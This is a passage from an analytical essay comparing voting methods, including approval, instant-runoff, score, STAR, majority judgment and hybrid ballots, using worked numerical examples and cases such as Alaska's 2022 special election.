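Errors cancel only if voters make different ones. Suppose every voter approves any candidate they value above 5 out of 10. Sixty percent of voters value candidate X at 6, and the rest value X at 0. Half of voters value candidate Y at 10, and the other half value Y at 4. Y's average utility is 7 and X's is 3.6, but X wins with 60% approval to Y's 50%. A larger electorate would not help, since the extra voters would all round their opinions the same way.

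This matters even when voters' cutoffs are not identical. If the approvals of any two voters have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard error for a candidate with 50% approval rises from half a percentage point to about five points in an electorate of 10,000. A sample of 100 independent voters would give about the same error, and adding more voters to the electorate barely reduces it.

The obvious cause of such a correlation is shared news about who can win. For example, Brams and Fishburn's article reports D. Roderick Kiewiet's estimates of how approval voting would have gone in the 1968 presidential election. Kiewiet used a survey that asked people how warmly they felt towards Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and George Wallace on a 100-degree scale. When he converted warm feelings into approvals, Nixon got 69.8%, Humphrey 60.8% and Wallace 21.3%. He then assumed that voters knew Wallace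 had no chance and used their ballots to choose between the other two. Nixon fell to 53.4% and Humphrey to 46.6%, while Wallace stayed at 21.3%.

The respondents' feelings are the same in both estimates. Nixon wins both times, but the second pair of figures is the result of a two-way race between Nixon and Humphrey. The second totals don't show that many people liked both men to some degree, because nearly everyone moved their cutoff for the same reason.

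In small electorates, even if voters' cutoffs are independent, the standard error can reach five points with 100 voters and ten points on a committee of 25, enough to obscure most differences in average utility.

### Second choices that IRV never counts

The argument Hamlin and Shentrup emphasize most is about the order in which voters rank candidates, not how strongly they prefer one to the next. In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Politics is so much worse because we use an atrocious 18th century voting system* (2018), Hamlin agreed that a ranking provides more information than an approval ballot. But he said an IRV count uses only each ballot's current top choice and "may not even look at the rest of your ballot".

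Suppose 1,000 people vote on the temperature of a room:

- 335 prefer hot to warm to cold.
- 333 prefer cold to warm to hot.
- 332 put warm first.

IRV eliminates warm, and the second choices of warm's supporters decide between hot and cold. The other 668 voters all ranked warm second, but their second choices never count because hot and cold both reach the final round. Yet warm would beat hot head-to-head by 665 votes to 335, and cold by 667 to 333.

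Approval voting can do better, but it isn't certain to. If everyone marks only a favourite, hot wins with 335 votes. Four second approvals for warm would change that result. But if all of warm's own supporters also mark hot, warm needs 336 second approvals to win.

The ranked ballots contain all the information needed to elect warm. A Condorcet count would elect warm, and so would a Borda count, with 1,332 points to at most 1,002 for either rival. The example is a strong objection to IRV, so it is fair to use against American ranked-choice campaigns, which usually propose IRV. It is not a strong objection to ranked ballots, and it does not support the wider claim that approval ballots are as informative as rankings.

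Shentrup makes a related complaint about the published totals. In an exit poll in New York City during the 2012 presidential election, voters tried several kinds of ballot. Jill Stein of the Green Party received 3.2% when voters could choose only one candidate and 3.9% under IRV, but 51.9% of voters approved her. Shentrup says that many of Barack Obama's supporters ranked her second and that the IRV totals hid this. Officials could fix that by publishing the second choices. The approval figure, meanwhile, doesn't show whether Obama's supporters admired Stein or merely had no objection to her, because he had 89.9% approval and they could approve her too at no risk to him.

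### Alaska in August 2022

Alaska's special election for the U.S. House on August 16, 2022, was much like the temperature example. The candidates were a Democrat, Mary Peltola, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. In *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, Clelland (2023) reconstructed the voters' rankings from the individual ballot records.

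| First choice | Ballots | Second choice Begich | Second choice Palin | Second choice Peltola | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

Begich had the fewest first choices, so officials eliminated him and moved his ballots to their second choices. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. Officials used only the second choices in the bottom row. Of the other 89,753, 91% were for Begich. Begich was the Condorcet winner on the full rankings, beating Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

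The 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second did especially badly, because their last choice, Peltola, won. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) point out in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* that if 6,000 of these voters had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won.

The Center for Election Science's *Why CES Advocates for Approval Voting Instead of RCV* oversimplifies a little when it blames vote-splitting, saying that 60% of voters preferred a Republican but divided their votes between two. IRV let Begich's supporters unite behind Palin, and only half of them did. The split cost Begich the election, but Palin would have lost to Peltola anyway.

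It is also unclear whether approval voting would have elected Begich. Clelland assumes that everyone who ranked one candidate would approve only that one, and that the same proportion of the other voters in each group would also approve their second choice. Begich overtakes Peltola once that proportion passes about 35%. Clelland gives the threshold as 1.36 approvals per ballot, but this seems to leave out the 56,309 voters who ranked only one candidate. Including them lowers it to about 1.25. Three-candidate races for alderman in St. Louis averaged 1.1 or 1.2 approvals per ballot, which is still below the threshold, so Clelland's conclusion that Peltola would probably still have won holds up, though the gap is smaller than it would be with a threshold of 1.36.

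In the podcast interview, Hamlin said approval voting can change a result even if only 10 or 15% of voters mark more than one candidate. In Alaska, that share would have been enough only if nearly all the extra approvals had gone to Begich.

Cases like this are rare. Clelland cites a study of 182 American IRV elections between 2004 and 2022 in which only two, Alaska's and the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, had a Condorcet winner who lost. When the same three candidates ran again in November 2022, Peltola won and was also the Condorcet winner. Burlington repealed IRV after its election, but Alaska has kept it. Sundlee (2026), in *Alaskans Vote to Keep Their Model Election System*, reports that a repeal measure was losing by 53.6% to 46.4% in November 2026 with 97% of ballots in, though the measure also covered open primaries and campaign finance.

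### "Broadly, not just intensely"

Winger (2026), in *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, reported on November 19 that supporters of approval voting in California had permission to start collecting the 546,651 signatures they need for a statewide initiative. The initiative would let voters mark any number of candidates in primaries other than presidential ones, and the two candidates with the most approvals would go on to the general election. The campaign hopes to put the proposal to voters in November 2028.

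In *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026), California Approves cites that year's June primary for governor, in which 61 candidates ran and the top two advanced with 28% and 24.6% of the vote. The group says approval voting would require candidates to "win broadly, not just intensely". A candidate with 51% support and 49% opposition could lose to a rival with 55 or 60% approval.

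This slogan fits badly with the claim that approval ballots capture strength of preference. Suppose 45 voters have utilities of 10, 0, 0 for A, B and C, six have 10, 6, 0, and 49 have 0, 6, 10. If they all approve the candidates above their own average, B wins with 55 approvals to A's 51 and C's 49. But B's total utility is only 330, against 510 for A and 490 for C. B wins through broad, lukewarm support, while A would win under IRV or a Condorcet count. People who think breadth should matter more than intensity may be happy with B, but they can't also claim that the result better reflects how much voters care.

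The general election further complicates the campaign's claim. A and B would both advance from this primary, and if the same people voted again, A would beat B by 51 to 49. With the earlier electorate of 51 and 49, B and A advance when B is a good compromise, and A and C advance when B is a poor one. The approval primary therefore responds to the difference in strength of preference, but A wins the two-candidate general election either way, as A would have in a ranked count.

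## The case for rating candidates on a numerical scale

Advocates of rating ballots tend to think that supporters of approval and ranked ballots are right in their criticisms of each other's ballots, and that scores can record what both leave out. The physicist Sean Carroll explains on the blog Preposterous Universe that rating ballots are attractive because voters can show that they love A, would grudgingly accept B and would hate to see C win.

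The mathematician Warren Smith co-founded the Center for Range Voting to promote score voting. The economist Claude Hillinger argued for "utilitarian voting", a family of methods, including approval and score voting, that differ in which numbers voters may use. In France, economists including Antoinette Baujard, Herrade Igersheim and Jean-François Laslier study "evaluative voting" and have tried it with voters during presidential elections. The Equal Vote Coalition, an American group, campaigns for STAR voting, which adds a runoff to score voting.

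The Center for Election Science, the main group campaigning for approval voting, does not oppose score voting, and it gives accessibility and cost as its main reasons for promoting only approval. Score voting has been used little in politics, however. The political philosopher Pierre-Étienne Vandamme points out in *The Right to Expressive Voting Methods* (2023) that no country uses ballots of this kind in general national elections.

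### How officials count the scores

In score voting, voters may give several candidates the same number, and the candidate with the highest total wins. A blank normally counts as zero, in which case totals and averages produce the same winner.

*Range Voting and the Mathematics of Democracy* describes Smith's preferred version, which uses a scale of 0 to 99 and elects the candidate with the highest average. The ballot may also let voters mark "no opinion", which leaves them out of that candidate's average. The candidate with the highest average can then differ from the one with the highest total. If ten admirers give an obscure candidate 99 and everyone else marks "no opinion", that candidate has a perfect average, so the rule needs some minimum number of ratings.

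The French researchers emphasize that voters can judge the candidates one at a time. Giving B a 4 doesn't limit the score a voter can give A, whereas on a strict ranking B can move up only if another candidate moves down. Vandamme thinks this suits how people form political opinions, and cites Rosema's research on Dutch voters, who evaluated the parties before choosing among them. On a rating ballot, voters only have to give the evaluations. Rosema studied ordinary Dutch elections and did not consider rating ballots, so the research makes Vandamme's point plausible but does not test it.

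STAR stands for "score then automatic runoff". Voters fill in one ballot, and officials go through it twice:

1. Each voter gives every candidate a score from 0 to 5.
2. Officials add up the scores, and the two candidates with the highest totals become finalists.
3. Officials count each ballot as one vote for whichever finalist it scores higher. A ballot that scores the finalists equally counts for neither.
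4. The finalist with more of these votes wins.

### Sixty voters against forty

Suppose 60 voters have utilities of 10, 8 and 0 for candidates A, B and C, and 40 voters have utilities of 6, 10 and 0. All of them vote sincerely. Under approval voting, each voter marks every candidate whose utility is above that voter's average, which is 6 in the first group and about 5.3 in the second.

| Method | Count for A, B, C | Winner |
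|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 100, 100, 0 | A and B tie |
| IRV | 60, 40, 0 | A |
| Score voting (0 to 10) | 840, 880, 0 | B |
| STAR voting (0 to 5) | 420, 440, 0, then A beats B by 60 to 40 | A |

All 100 voters have a clear preference between A and B, but their approval ballots are identical. The rankings show that 60 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B, but not that B's supporters have the stronger preference. Each of A's 60 supporters would be 2 points worse off under B, a total of 120 points, while each of B's 40 supporters would be 4 points worse off under A, a total of 160. Score voting elects B because 160 is more than 120.

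People who believe that elections should maximize total utility will prefer B, and people who believe in majority rule will prefer A. The first group must also assume that a point means the same to both sets of voters, which many theorists dispute. A's supporters also have a reason to understate how much they like B, because if they gave B a 7 instead of an 8, B's total would fall to 820 and A would win.

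Saari and Van Newenhizen's complaint about indeterminacy also applies to score voting. *Range Voting and the Mathematics of Democracy* includes an election with eleven voters and six candidates in which any of the six could win under score voting while every voter's ranking stays the same. Advocates of score voting can reply, as advocates of approval voting did, that the voters' strengths of preference have changed.

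A can also win with rating ballots. Majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade, would choose A in this example because more than half the voters give A the top grade.

### What STAR's runoff gives up and what it protects

In STAR voting, the gaps between a voter's scores affect which two candidates reach the runoff, but not how the ballot counts in it. A ballot that scores finalist A at 5 and finalist B at 4 counts the same in the runoff as one that scores them at 5 and 0.

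This can greatly reduce utility. In the earlier example, 51 voters preferred A to B to C and 49 preferred C to B to A, and their rankings didn't show whether B was a good compromise. If B is a good one, with a utility of 9 out of 10 for everybody, voters might score B at 4 out of 5. B then gets 400 points to A's 255 and C's 245, but A beats B in the runoff by 51 to 49. If B is a poor compromise, A meets C in the runoff and again wins by 51 to 49. STAR therefore elects A in both cases, as IRV does, even though STAR ballots distinguish the two cases. Score voting elects B in the first case and A in the second.

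In exchange, STAR lets the majority rate a rival more candidly. In the 60–40 election, the 4s that A's supporters give B make A lose under score voting, but under STAR they can only help B reach the runoff, not win it.

STAR's runoff also protects voters who dislike every candidate. Vandamme values rating ballots partly because a voter can prefer one candidate and still give that candidate a bad grade. Under score voting, doing so weakens the ballot, since a voter who gives the least bad candidate 1 and the rest 0 has a fifth of the effect of someone who gives that candidate 5 and the rest 0. If that candidate reaches the runoff under STAR, each ballot counts as one full vote.

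STAR also does well in the earlier example of 1,000 people choosing a room temperature, in which IRV eliminates the Condorcet winner, "warm". Suppose everyone gives their first choice 5 points and their second choice only 1. Warm leads with 2,328 points, while hot has at most 2,007 and cold at most 1,997. Warm then wins the runoff against either of them.

A Condorcet winner who reaches the runoff always wins it, but may not get that far. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, joins the 60–40 election, and every voter gives D the same score as B. B and D then have 440 points each and A has 420, so A misses the runoff even though 60 of the 100 voters like A best. B or D wins on a tie-break. If A's supporters had scored D at 3 instead of 4, D would have had 380 points, and A would have reached the runoff and won. STAR therefore fails later-no-harm, as approval and score voting do, and a party may gain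 by running two similar candidates.

### Arrow's theorem

Rating ballots also have a theoretical selling point. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules that turn voters' rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more candidates, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and always meet these three conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
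- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two. Theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else thinks.

Among the nine voters from the discussion of spoilers, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so comparing the candidates one pair at a time produces a cycle instead of a collective ranking. Breaking the cycle means overruling one of the majorities because of how voters rank a third candidate, which violates independence. Arrow proved that replacing majority rule with another way of combining rankings doesn't avoid the problem.

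Arrow's theorem assumes that a voting rule uses only voters' rankings of the candidates. Any such rule must produce the same result for two electorates that rank the candidates identically. Score voting can elect different candidates from the same rankings, so the theorem does not apply to it.

*Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a page on Smith's website, checks score voting against each of Arrow's conditions and finds that it meets them all. No single voter can dictate the result. If every voter scores A above B, A has the higher total. A voter's score for C doesn't affect the scores that voter gives A and B. The page accuses Arrow of choosing to "define a lot of voting systems as not being voting systems". This is a little unfair, because Arrow left scores out on the grounds that he considered it meaningless to compare how strongly different people feel.

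Arrow later became more sympathetic. A 2016 update to *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem* reports that he agreed in a recorded interview in October 2012 that the theorem doesn't apply to score voting. In that interview, the Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, he also said he was inclined to think that a scoring system with a few classes was "probably the best". This tentative opinion supports a short scale better than it supports Smith's scale of 0 to 99.

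### When voters rescale their scores

Advocates often go further and say that score voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. *Range voting* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, flatly denies this. Whether the claim holds depends on what voters do when the list of candidates changes.

Suppose C, whom everyone scores zero in the 60–40 election, withdraws. If the other scores stay the same, B still beats A by 440 to 420 on the 0 to 5 scale. But with only two candidates left to score, each of A's supporters can increase A's margin over B on their ballot from one point to five by giving B 0 instead of 4. B's supporters have the same reason to spread out their scores. If everyone gives their favourite 5 and the other candidate 0, A wins by 300 to 200. C's withdrawal has then changed the winner, although no one has changed their mind about A or B.

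A different scale would not solve this problem. If voters always give their favourite the top score and their least favourite the bottom one, score voting with two candidates is a majority vote. Among the nine voters, each candidate would lose a majority vote to one of the others, so whoever wins the three-way race would lose if one particular rival dropped out. Cohen's objection to the promise that approval voting avoids spoilers therefore applies equally to score voting.

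Under STAR, adding a candidate can change the winner even if voters don't rescale their scores. When D joined the 60–40 election, A lost although nobody's scores for A, B or C had changed.

Score voting is independent of irrelevant alternatives only if voters use fixed standards, so that a 4 means the same whoever else is running. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, doubts that voters have such standards. In an interview excerpted in *Eric Maskin on Range Voting*, he says scores make sense for Olympic diving, where judges have well-defined criteria, but that it is "not so clear how you judge candidates". Advocates can reply that voters need only compare the candidates in front of them, but voters who do this are likely to change their scores when the field changes. This weakens the claim that score voting escapes Arrow's theorem, although scores still contain information that rankings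 lack.

### The ballot closest to a voter's opinion

So far, the argument for ratings has concerned who wins. Some theorists think voters also benefit from expressing an opinion, whatever the result. This would help explain why people vote in large elections, where a single ballot almost never decides the outcome.

Aragones, Gilboa and Weiss (2009), in *Making Statements and Approval Voting*, modeled voters who care only about making a statement, an assumption they admit is extreme. Each party has a position on every issue. Voters state a party's position by voting for it alone, the average of several parties' positions by approving them all, and zero on every issue by abstaining. Each voter chooses the statement closest to his or her own opinions.

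In one example, positions on free trade and legal abortion are scored from −1 (opposition) to 1 (support). One party is at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, 1), so they disagree only about trade. A voter at (0, 0.8) has no view on trade and mostly supports legal abortion. Voting for either party expresses a position about 1.02 away from the voter's own, so the voter would rather abstain, which is 0.8 away. Approving both parties expresses the position (0, 1), which is only 0.2 away.

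Aragones and colleagues assume that parties and voters take sides at random on every issue, and that there are as many parties as issues. As the number of issues grows, the probability that a voter abstains approaches 1 when voters can choose only one party, but approaches 0 under approval voting.

Klein (2020), in *Expressive voting, graded interests and participation*, objects to treating an approval ballot as an average. If a moderate's opinions lay exactly halfway between those of two extremist parties, the model would have the moderate approve both extremists and no moderate party, even if the extremists were the two parties he or she liked least. If everyone shared these opinions and voted this way, an extremist would win.

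Klein's numerical example has nine issues. The voter leans mildly one way or the other on four of them and is neutral on the rest. The moderate parties share all four leanings and are about 2.6 away from the voter. One extremist party supports everything and another opposes everything, and each is about 3.1 away. Approving both extremists counts as taking their average position, which is zero on every issue and only 0.67 from the voter. The example has a small flaw, because abstaining also counts as zero on every issue and so suits the voter equally well. Adding a tenth issue on which the voter and every party fully agree fixes this. The extremists' average is still 0.67 from the voter, but the abstaining position is now 1.2 away, so Klein's criticism stands.

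In an earlier paper, *Expressive Voting*, Klein argues that voters choosing a single winner are unlikely to think in terms of coalitions. He proposes that they approve each party that agrees with them on a large enough share of the issues, giving more weight to the issues they care about. This rule removes much of approval voting's advantage. If the required share exceeds half by a fixed margin, and parties again take random positions, the chance that a voter with broad interests can approve any party approaches zero as the number of issues grows.

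Klein extends the model to rating ballots by giving each grade its own threshold, and asks whether a voter would give at least two parties different grades. When there are many issues, a voter who cares about many of them agrees with nearly every random party about half the time, so all the parties tend to get the same grade unless a threshold is exactly at half. Adding grades elsewhere on the scale doesn't help. Voters could avoid this by stretching the scale to fit the parties on offer, but then they would abandon the fixed standards that score voting needs in order to meet Arrow's conditions.

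A simpler version of the idea compares ballots with voters' opinions of the candidates. Suppose a voter's opinion of three candidates is (1, 0.6, 0). The closest single-choice ballot is (1, 0, 0), which is 0.6 away. The closest approval ballot is (1, 1, 0), which is 0.4 away, or about 0.51 if the two approvals are averaged to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Scores of 5, 3 and 0 out of 5 match the opinion exactly.

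A ranking can be included in the comparison if its places are treated as evenly spaced, at 1, 0.5 and 0, as in the Borda count. The last column below gives the average distance when the voter's opinion of the second choice is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Ballot | Distance from (1, 0.6, 0) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Ranking, evenly spaced | 0.1 | 0.25 |
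| Rating from 0 to 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rating from 0 to 99 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |

By this measure, approval and ranked ballots are equally expressive on average. An approval ballot is closer to the voter's actual opinions when their opinion of the second choice is above 0.75 or below 0.25, and a ranking is closer when it is in between. Ratings are much closer than either, but a scale of 0 to 5 already achieves most of the improvement. A longer scale will always score better on this measure, even if its distinctions are finer than voters can make.

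### A right to an expressive ballot

Vandamme argues that voters are entitled to a ballot that lets them express their preferences in more detail. In his view, the right to vote rests on the more basic rights to express one's preferences on important political questions and to have them taken into account equally. In an ideal democracy, citizens would hear one another out at length, but people in large countries don't have time for that, so they vote instead. This reasoning doesn't require the simplest possible ballot. Vandamme thinks officials should collect more detailed opinions if they can do so quickly, simultaneously and transparently, unless they have a good reason not to.

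One objection is that citizens can already express themselves in detail by writing articles, signing petitions or joining protests. Vandamme answers that officials have to count votes, whereas nobody has to take notice of an article. Voting is also the most accessible form of political expression for people without money or much education.

If expression matters more when it is sure to be taken into account, then how officials count ballots matters as well as what voters can write on them. A second choice that an IRV count never reaches would be worth less to the voter than one that affects the result. So would the size of the gap between the two finalists' scores under STAR, which the runoff ignores. Score voting, by contrast, uses every number on every ballot.

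Vandamme ranks voting methods by how expressive they are, with single-choice voting at the bottom, ranked voting higher and evaluative voting above that. This order is right for a scale with enough scores. But he also counts approval voting as the simplest kind of evaluative voting, and the order does not hold there, because an approval ballot and a ranking each contain information the other lacks.

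He also doesn't think that expression should override everything else. He acknowledges that voters with extreme opinions may have more influence under score voting than moderates do, and he imagines a referendum on basic income in which a ballot more expressive than a plain yes or no backfires. Voters choose one of four options: "No" or one of three versions of a basic income. "No" gets 30% and the three versions get 25%, 23% and 22%, so "No" wins even though 70% of voters want a basic income and would prefer any version of it to none.

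## Ballots between approval and full rating

An approval ballot has two levels, and Smith's preferred rating ballot has a hundred. Some designs in between offer a handful of levels, often with names instead of numbers. Others keep the approval marks and add some ranking of the candidates. With several of these designs, the count responds less to strength of preference than approval voting does, even though the ballots collect more detail.

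### Majority judgment

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment in 2007. Voters give each candidate a grade in words, such as Excellent, Good, Fair, Poor or Reject, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst. With an even number of voters, the lower of the two middle grades is used, so more than half the voters always gave the candidate that grade or better.

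Suppose five voters grade X as Excellent, Good, Good, Poor and Reject, and Y as Excellent, Excellent, Fair, Fair and Fair. If the higher median grade wins, X beats Y, with a median of Good against Fair. If the grades are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points and the higher total wins, Y beats X by 14 to 11. Under approval voting, X wins by three to two if voters approve every candidate they grade Good or better, but Y wins by five to three if they also approve those they grade Fair.

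| Voters who gave at least this grade | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 2 |
| Good | 3 | 2 |
| Fair | 3 | 5 |
| Poor | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 11 | 14 |

Each of the first four rows shows the result of an approval election in which every voter uses that row's grade as the cutoff. Score voting adds the rows together. Majority judgment starts at the top row and moves down until a candidate has the support of more than half the voters, as X does at Good.

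Two candidates often have the same median grade. Majority judgment then compares the shares of voters who graded each candidate above the median and below it. The candidate with the largest of these four shares wins if it is a share above the median and loses if it is a share below.

In *Electoral reform*, Laraki (2022) describes a poll of 737 voters before the 2012 French presidential election that came down to this rule. On a scale of seven grades, the Socialist François Hollande and the centrist François Bayrou both had a median of Good. Hollande had 45.05% of his grades above Good and 43.28% below, while Bayrou had 34.06% above and 40.71% below. Hollande won because his 45.05% was the largest of these four shares. If one voter in a hundred had moved him from above Good to below it, Bayrou would have won instead. Approval voting could also have put either candidate ahead, since Bayrou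 leads by 59.3% to 56.7% with a cutoff of Good and Hollande leads by 45.1% to 34.1% with a cutoff of Very Good.

### Why its authors reject two grades and sums

In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, Balinski and Laraki (2022) wrote that an approval ballot's two grades are "too few." They cite experiments showing that Approve is not the opposite of Disapprove, so officials can't safely treat a missing approval as a bad opinion. Voters who dislike every candidate also can't use an approval ballot to both say so and show which one they dislike least. Laraki cites the 2017 French runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, which had 5.5 million fewer valid votes than the first round. Under majority judgment, voters who disliked both could have graded one Poor and the other Inadequate.

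Balinski and Laraki argue that rankings don't solve the problem, because one voter may admire a second choice whom another can hardly stand. *Judge: Don't Vote!* also describes what happened when figure skating officials converted judges' marks into rankings. At the 1997 European Championships, Philippe Candeloro was third with one skater still to perform. That skater finished sixth, but the recalculated rankings moved Candeloro up to second, ahead of a rival who had been beating him.

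Majority judgment keeps the grades but compares candidates by their median grade instead of the sum. Laraki objects that sums make sense only if the steps between grades have known sizes. In the five-voter example, Y wins if the grades count for 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, but X wins by 11.5 to 11 if they count for 4, 3.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The median depends only on the order of the grades, so X wins either way.

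Laraki also considers sums the easiest method to manipulate. A voter who raises a candidate's score always raises the total, but raising a grade that is already above the median doesn't change the median. If the two voters who gave Y Excellent are also the ones who gave X Poor and Reject, they can't help Y any further. But if one of them had given X Good instead, that voter could elect Y by changing the grade to Reject, which would lower X's median to Poor.

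His third complaint is that sums strongly favour centrists, but the 2012 poll is not an example of this. With scores from 6 down to 0, Hollande would still have won, averaging 3.00 to Bayrou's 2.79.

Majority judgment is less responsive to strength of preference because it ignores the sizes of the gaps between grades. In the earlier election with 51 voters on one side and 49 on the other, approval voting elected B only when B was a good compromise. Under majority judgment, if voters give their favourite the top grade and other candidates lower ones, A has the highest median whether or not B is a good compromise.

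### Objections to the median

Brams, in *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, points out that choosing the winner by median grade can elect a candidate whom only one voter prefers. Suppose two voters grade P Good and Q Excellent, two grade P Reject and Q Poor, and a fifth grades P Good and Q Fair. P wins with a median of Good to Q's Fair, although four of the five voters prefer Q. Brams shows that adding up scores can have the same result. If one voter gives A 6 points and B 1, and four voters give A 1 and B 2, A wins by 10 to 9.

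In *The Paradox of Grading Systems*, Brams argues that approval voting rules out the conflict between the grades and the voters' comparisons of the candidates. With only two grades, the candidate with more approvals is always placed above the other on more ballots. But if the five voters approve everyone they consider Good or better, P still wins, by three approvals to two. The four voters who prefer Q approve both candidates or neither, so the conflict disappears only because the ballots don't record their preference.

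Critics also object that majority judgment can reject a Condorcet winner. Laraki replies that majority rule can itself go wrong, even with two candidates:

| Share of voters | Grade for M | Grade for N |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

N wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. But M has more grades of Excellent than N, by 40% to 36%, and fewer of Inadequate, by 24% to 30%. Laraki calls this the domination paradox and says that any good method must elect M. Majority judgment elects M on its tie rule, because both candidates have a median of Acceptable and the 40% who grade M above it are the largest share above or below either median. Laraki's argument for M is good only for people who think one voter's Excellent is comparable with another's. It also depends on the majority grading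 honestly, because majority judgment would elect N if all 60% gave N Excellent and M Inadequate.

Another objection is the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying home. Suppose a sixth voter joins the election between X and Y and grades X Poor and Y Reject. X's median falls from Good to Poor, while Y's remains Fair, so Y wins. The new voter preferred X, who would have won without that ballot.

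Laraki answers that a single voter is less likely to cause this paradox than to face a tie under ordinary single-choice voting. He adds that every method that always elects a Condorcet winner has the same flaw, so critics can't fairly demand that majority judgment both avoid the paradox and always elect a Condorcet winner. Balinski and Laraki also proved that the paradox can't occur with only three grades. The point about probability is less reassuring for groups of voters, because if each of the six voters were replaced by 1,000, the last 1,000 would still defeat the candidate they preferred.

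Voters may also disagree about what the grades mean. Laraki replies that two grades of Excellent have much more in common than two first places on a ranking, since voters may consider their first choice anything from excellent to mediocre. That is plausible, but majority judgment, like score voting, escapes Arrow's theorem only if voters keep the same standards when the list of candidates changes.

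One large trial of majority judgment was the Primaire Populaire, an unofficial primary for the French left in which about 400,000 people voted in January 2022. Laraki reports that voters used the whole scale, and that the winner received a median grade of Very Good while the next two candidates received Good.

### For, neutral or against

A simpler way to extend approval voting is to add a third level. In 1989 the political scientist Dan Felsenthal proposed letting voters mark themselves as for, neutral or against each candidate. A candidate's score is the number of votes for minus the number against, and the highest score wins. Hillinger later recommended the same scale for general elections.

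The middle level lets voters separate candidates they oppose from those they have no opinion about, whom approval ballots group together. It also gives voters a place for a second choice they neither love nor hate. But it would not distinguish all three voters in the first example. If they use the middle level to preserve their order of preference, Voters 1 and 2 cast the same ballot, as they did with rankings. If they round each utility to the nearest level, Voters 1 and 3 cast the same ballot, as they did under approval voting.

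When every voter marks every candidate, counting the three levels as 1, 0 and −1 elects the same candidate as counting them as 2, 1 and 0. The winner can differ if voters leave blanks, because a blank would normally count as neutral on the first scale and as the worst level on the second. French researchers have tried both scales, according to Delemazure.

Suppose 10 of 100 voters are for a newcomer, five are against, and 85 leave the line blank. An incumbent has 48 votes for, 45 against and seven marked neutral. If blanks count as neutral, the newcomer wins with a net score of 5 to the incumbent's 3, although only 15 voters have expressed an opinion of her. If blanks count as against, her score falls to −80 and the incumbent wins. Counting blanks as neutral can therefore elect someone most voters have never heard of, while counting them as against treats voters who don't know a candidate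 as if they opposed her.

### Adding an order to approval marks

Officials can hold a second round to find out which of the two leading candidates voters prefer, instead of adding levels to the ballot. In approval with a runoff, which St. Louis uses, voters approve any number of candidates in the first round, and the two with the most approvals advance.

Delemazure argues for using this in France, where voters may choose only one candidate in the first round. In the 2002 presidential election, the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, narrowly missed the runoff with 16.18% of the vote, behind the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen with 16.86%. Jospin had shared the left's votes with seven other candidates. Polls had predicted a nearly even runoff between Jospin and President Jacques Chirac, who instead beat Le Pen with 82.21%. With approval ballots, left-wing voters could have supported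 both Jospin and a smaller party.

A runoff also ensures that the winner has a majority over at least one rival. But a party with two similar candidates could take both places. If 55 voters approve both and the other 45 approve only an opponent, those 45 have no candidate in the runoff. As in the California proposal, strength of preference does not affect the runoff's result.

Brams and Sanver proposed two methods that need only one round of voting. In one of them, preference approval voting, voters rank all the candidates and mark which ones they approve. If no more than one candidate has majority approval, the candidate with the most approvals wins. If several have it, the one of these who beats the others head to head wins, and approval totals settle any cycle.

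Fallback voting is essentially Bucklin voting in which voters rank only the candidates they approve. Officials add lower choices to the totals until at least one candidate has support from more than half the voters. If several candidates reach a majority at the same time, the one with the most support wins, and if none does, the most approved candidate wins.

These methods use preferences that approval ballots don't record. The earlier 60–40 election was a tie under approval voting, but both methods elect A, whom 60 voters preferred. In Brams and Sanver's example with eight voters, everyone approves Y, but fallback voting elects W, whom six voters rank first or second.

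However, neither method makes a second approval safe. In the nine-voter election, A's four supporters make A lose under both methods if they also approve B and everyone else approves only a favourite. Unlike approval voting, the two methods also don't respond to how good a compromise candidate is. With 51 voters on one side and 49 on the other, A wins whether B is a good or bad compromise, because A has a majority of first choices and beats everyone head to head.

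### Ranking candidates equally

*Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (Delemazure and Peters, 2024) combines approval and ranking differently, in a method called Approval-IRV that lets voters give several candidates the same rank. In each round, a ballot gives one full vote to every candidate it ranks highest among those remaining. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and repeat the count until one remains.

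In their example with five voters and four candidates, the count goes as follows:

| Voter | Ballot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, then C, then D | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B and D, then C | A, B, D | A, B, D | A, B |
| 3 | B, then A and C, then D | B | B | B |
| 4 | C, then A, then B and D | C | A | A |
| 5 | D, then A, then C, then B | D | D | A |
| Votes for A, B, C, D | | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 3, 3, –, 2 | 4, 3, –, – |

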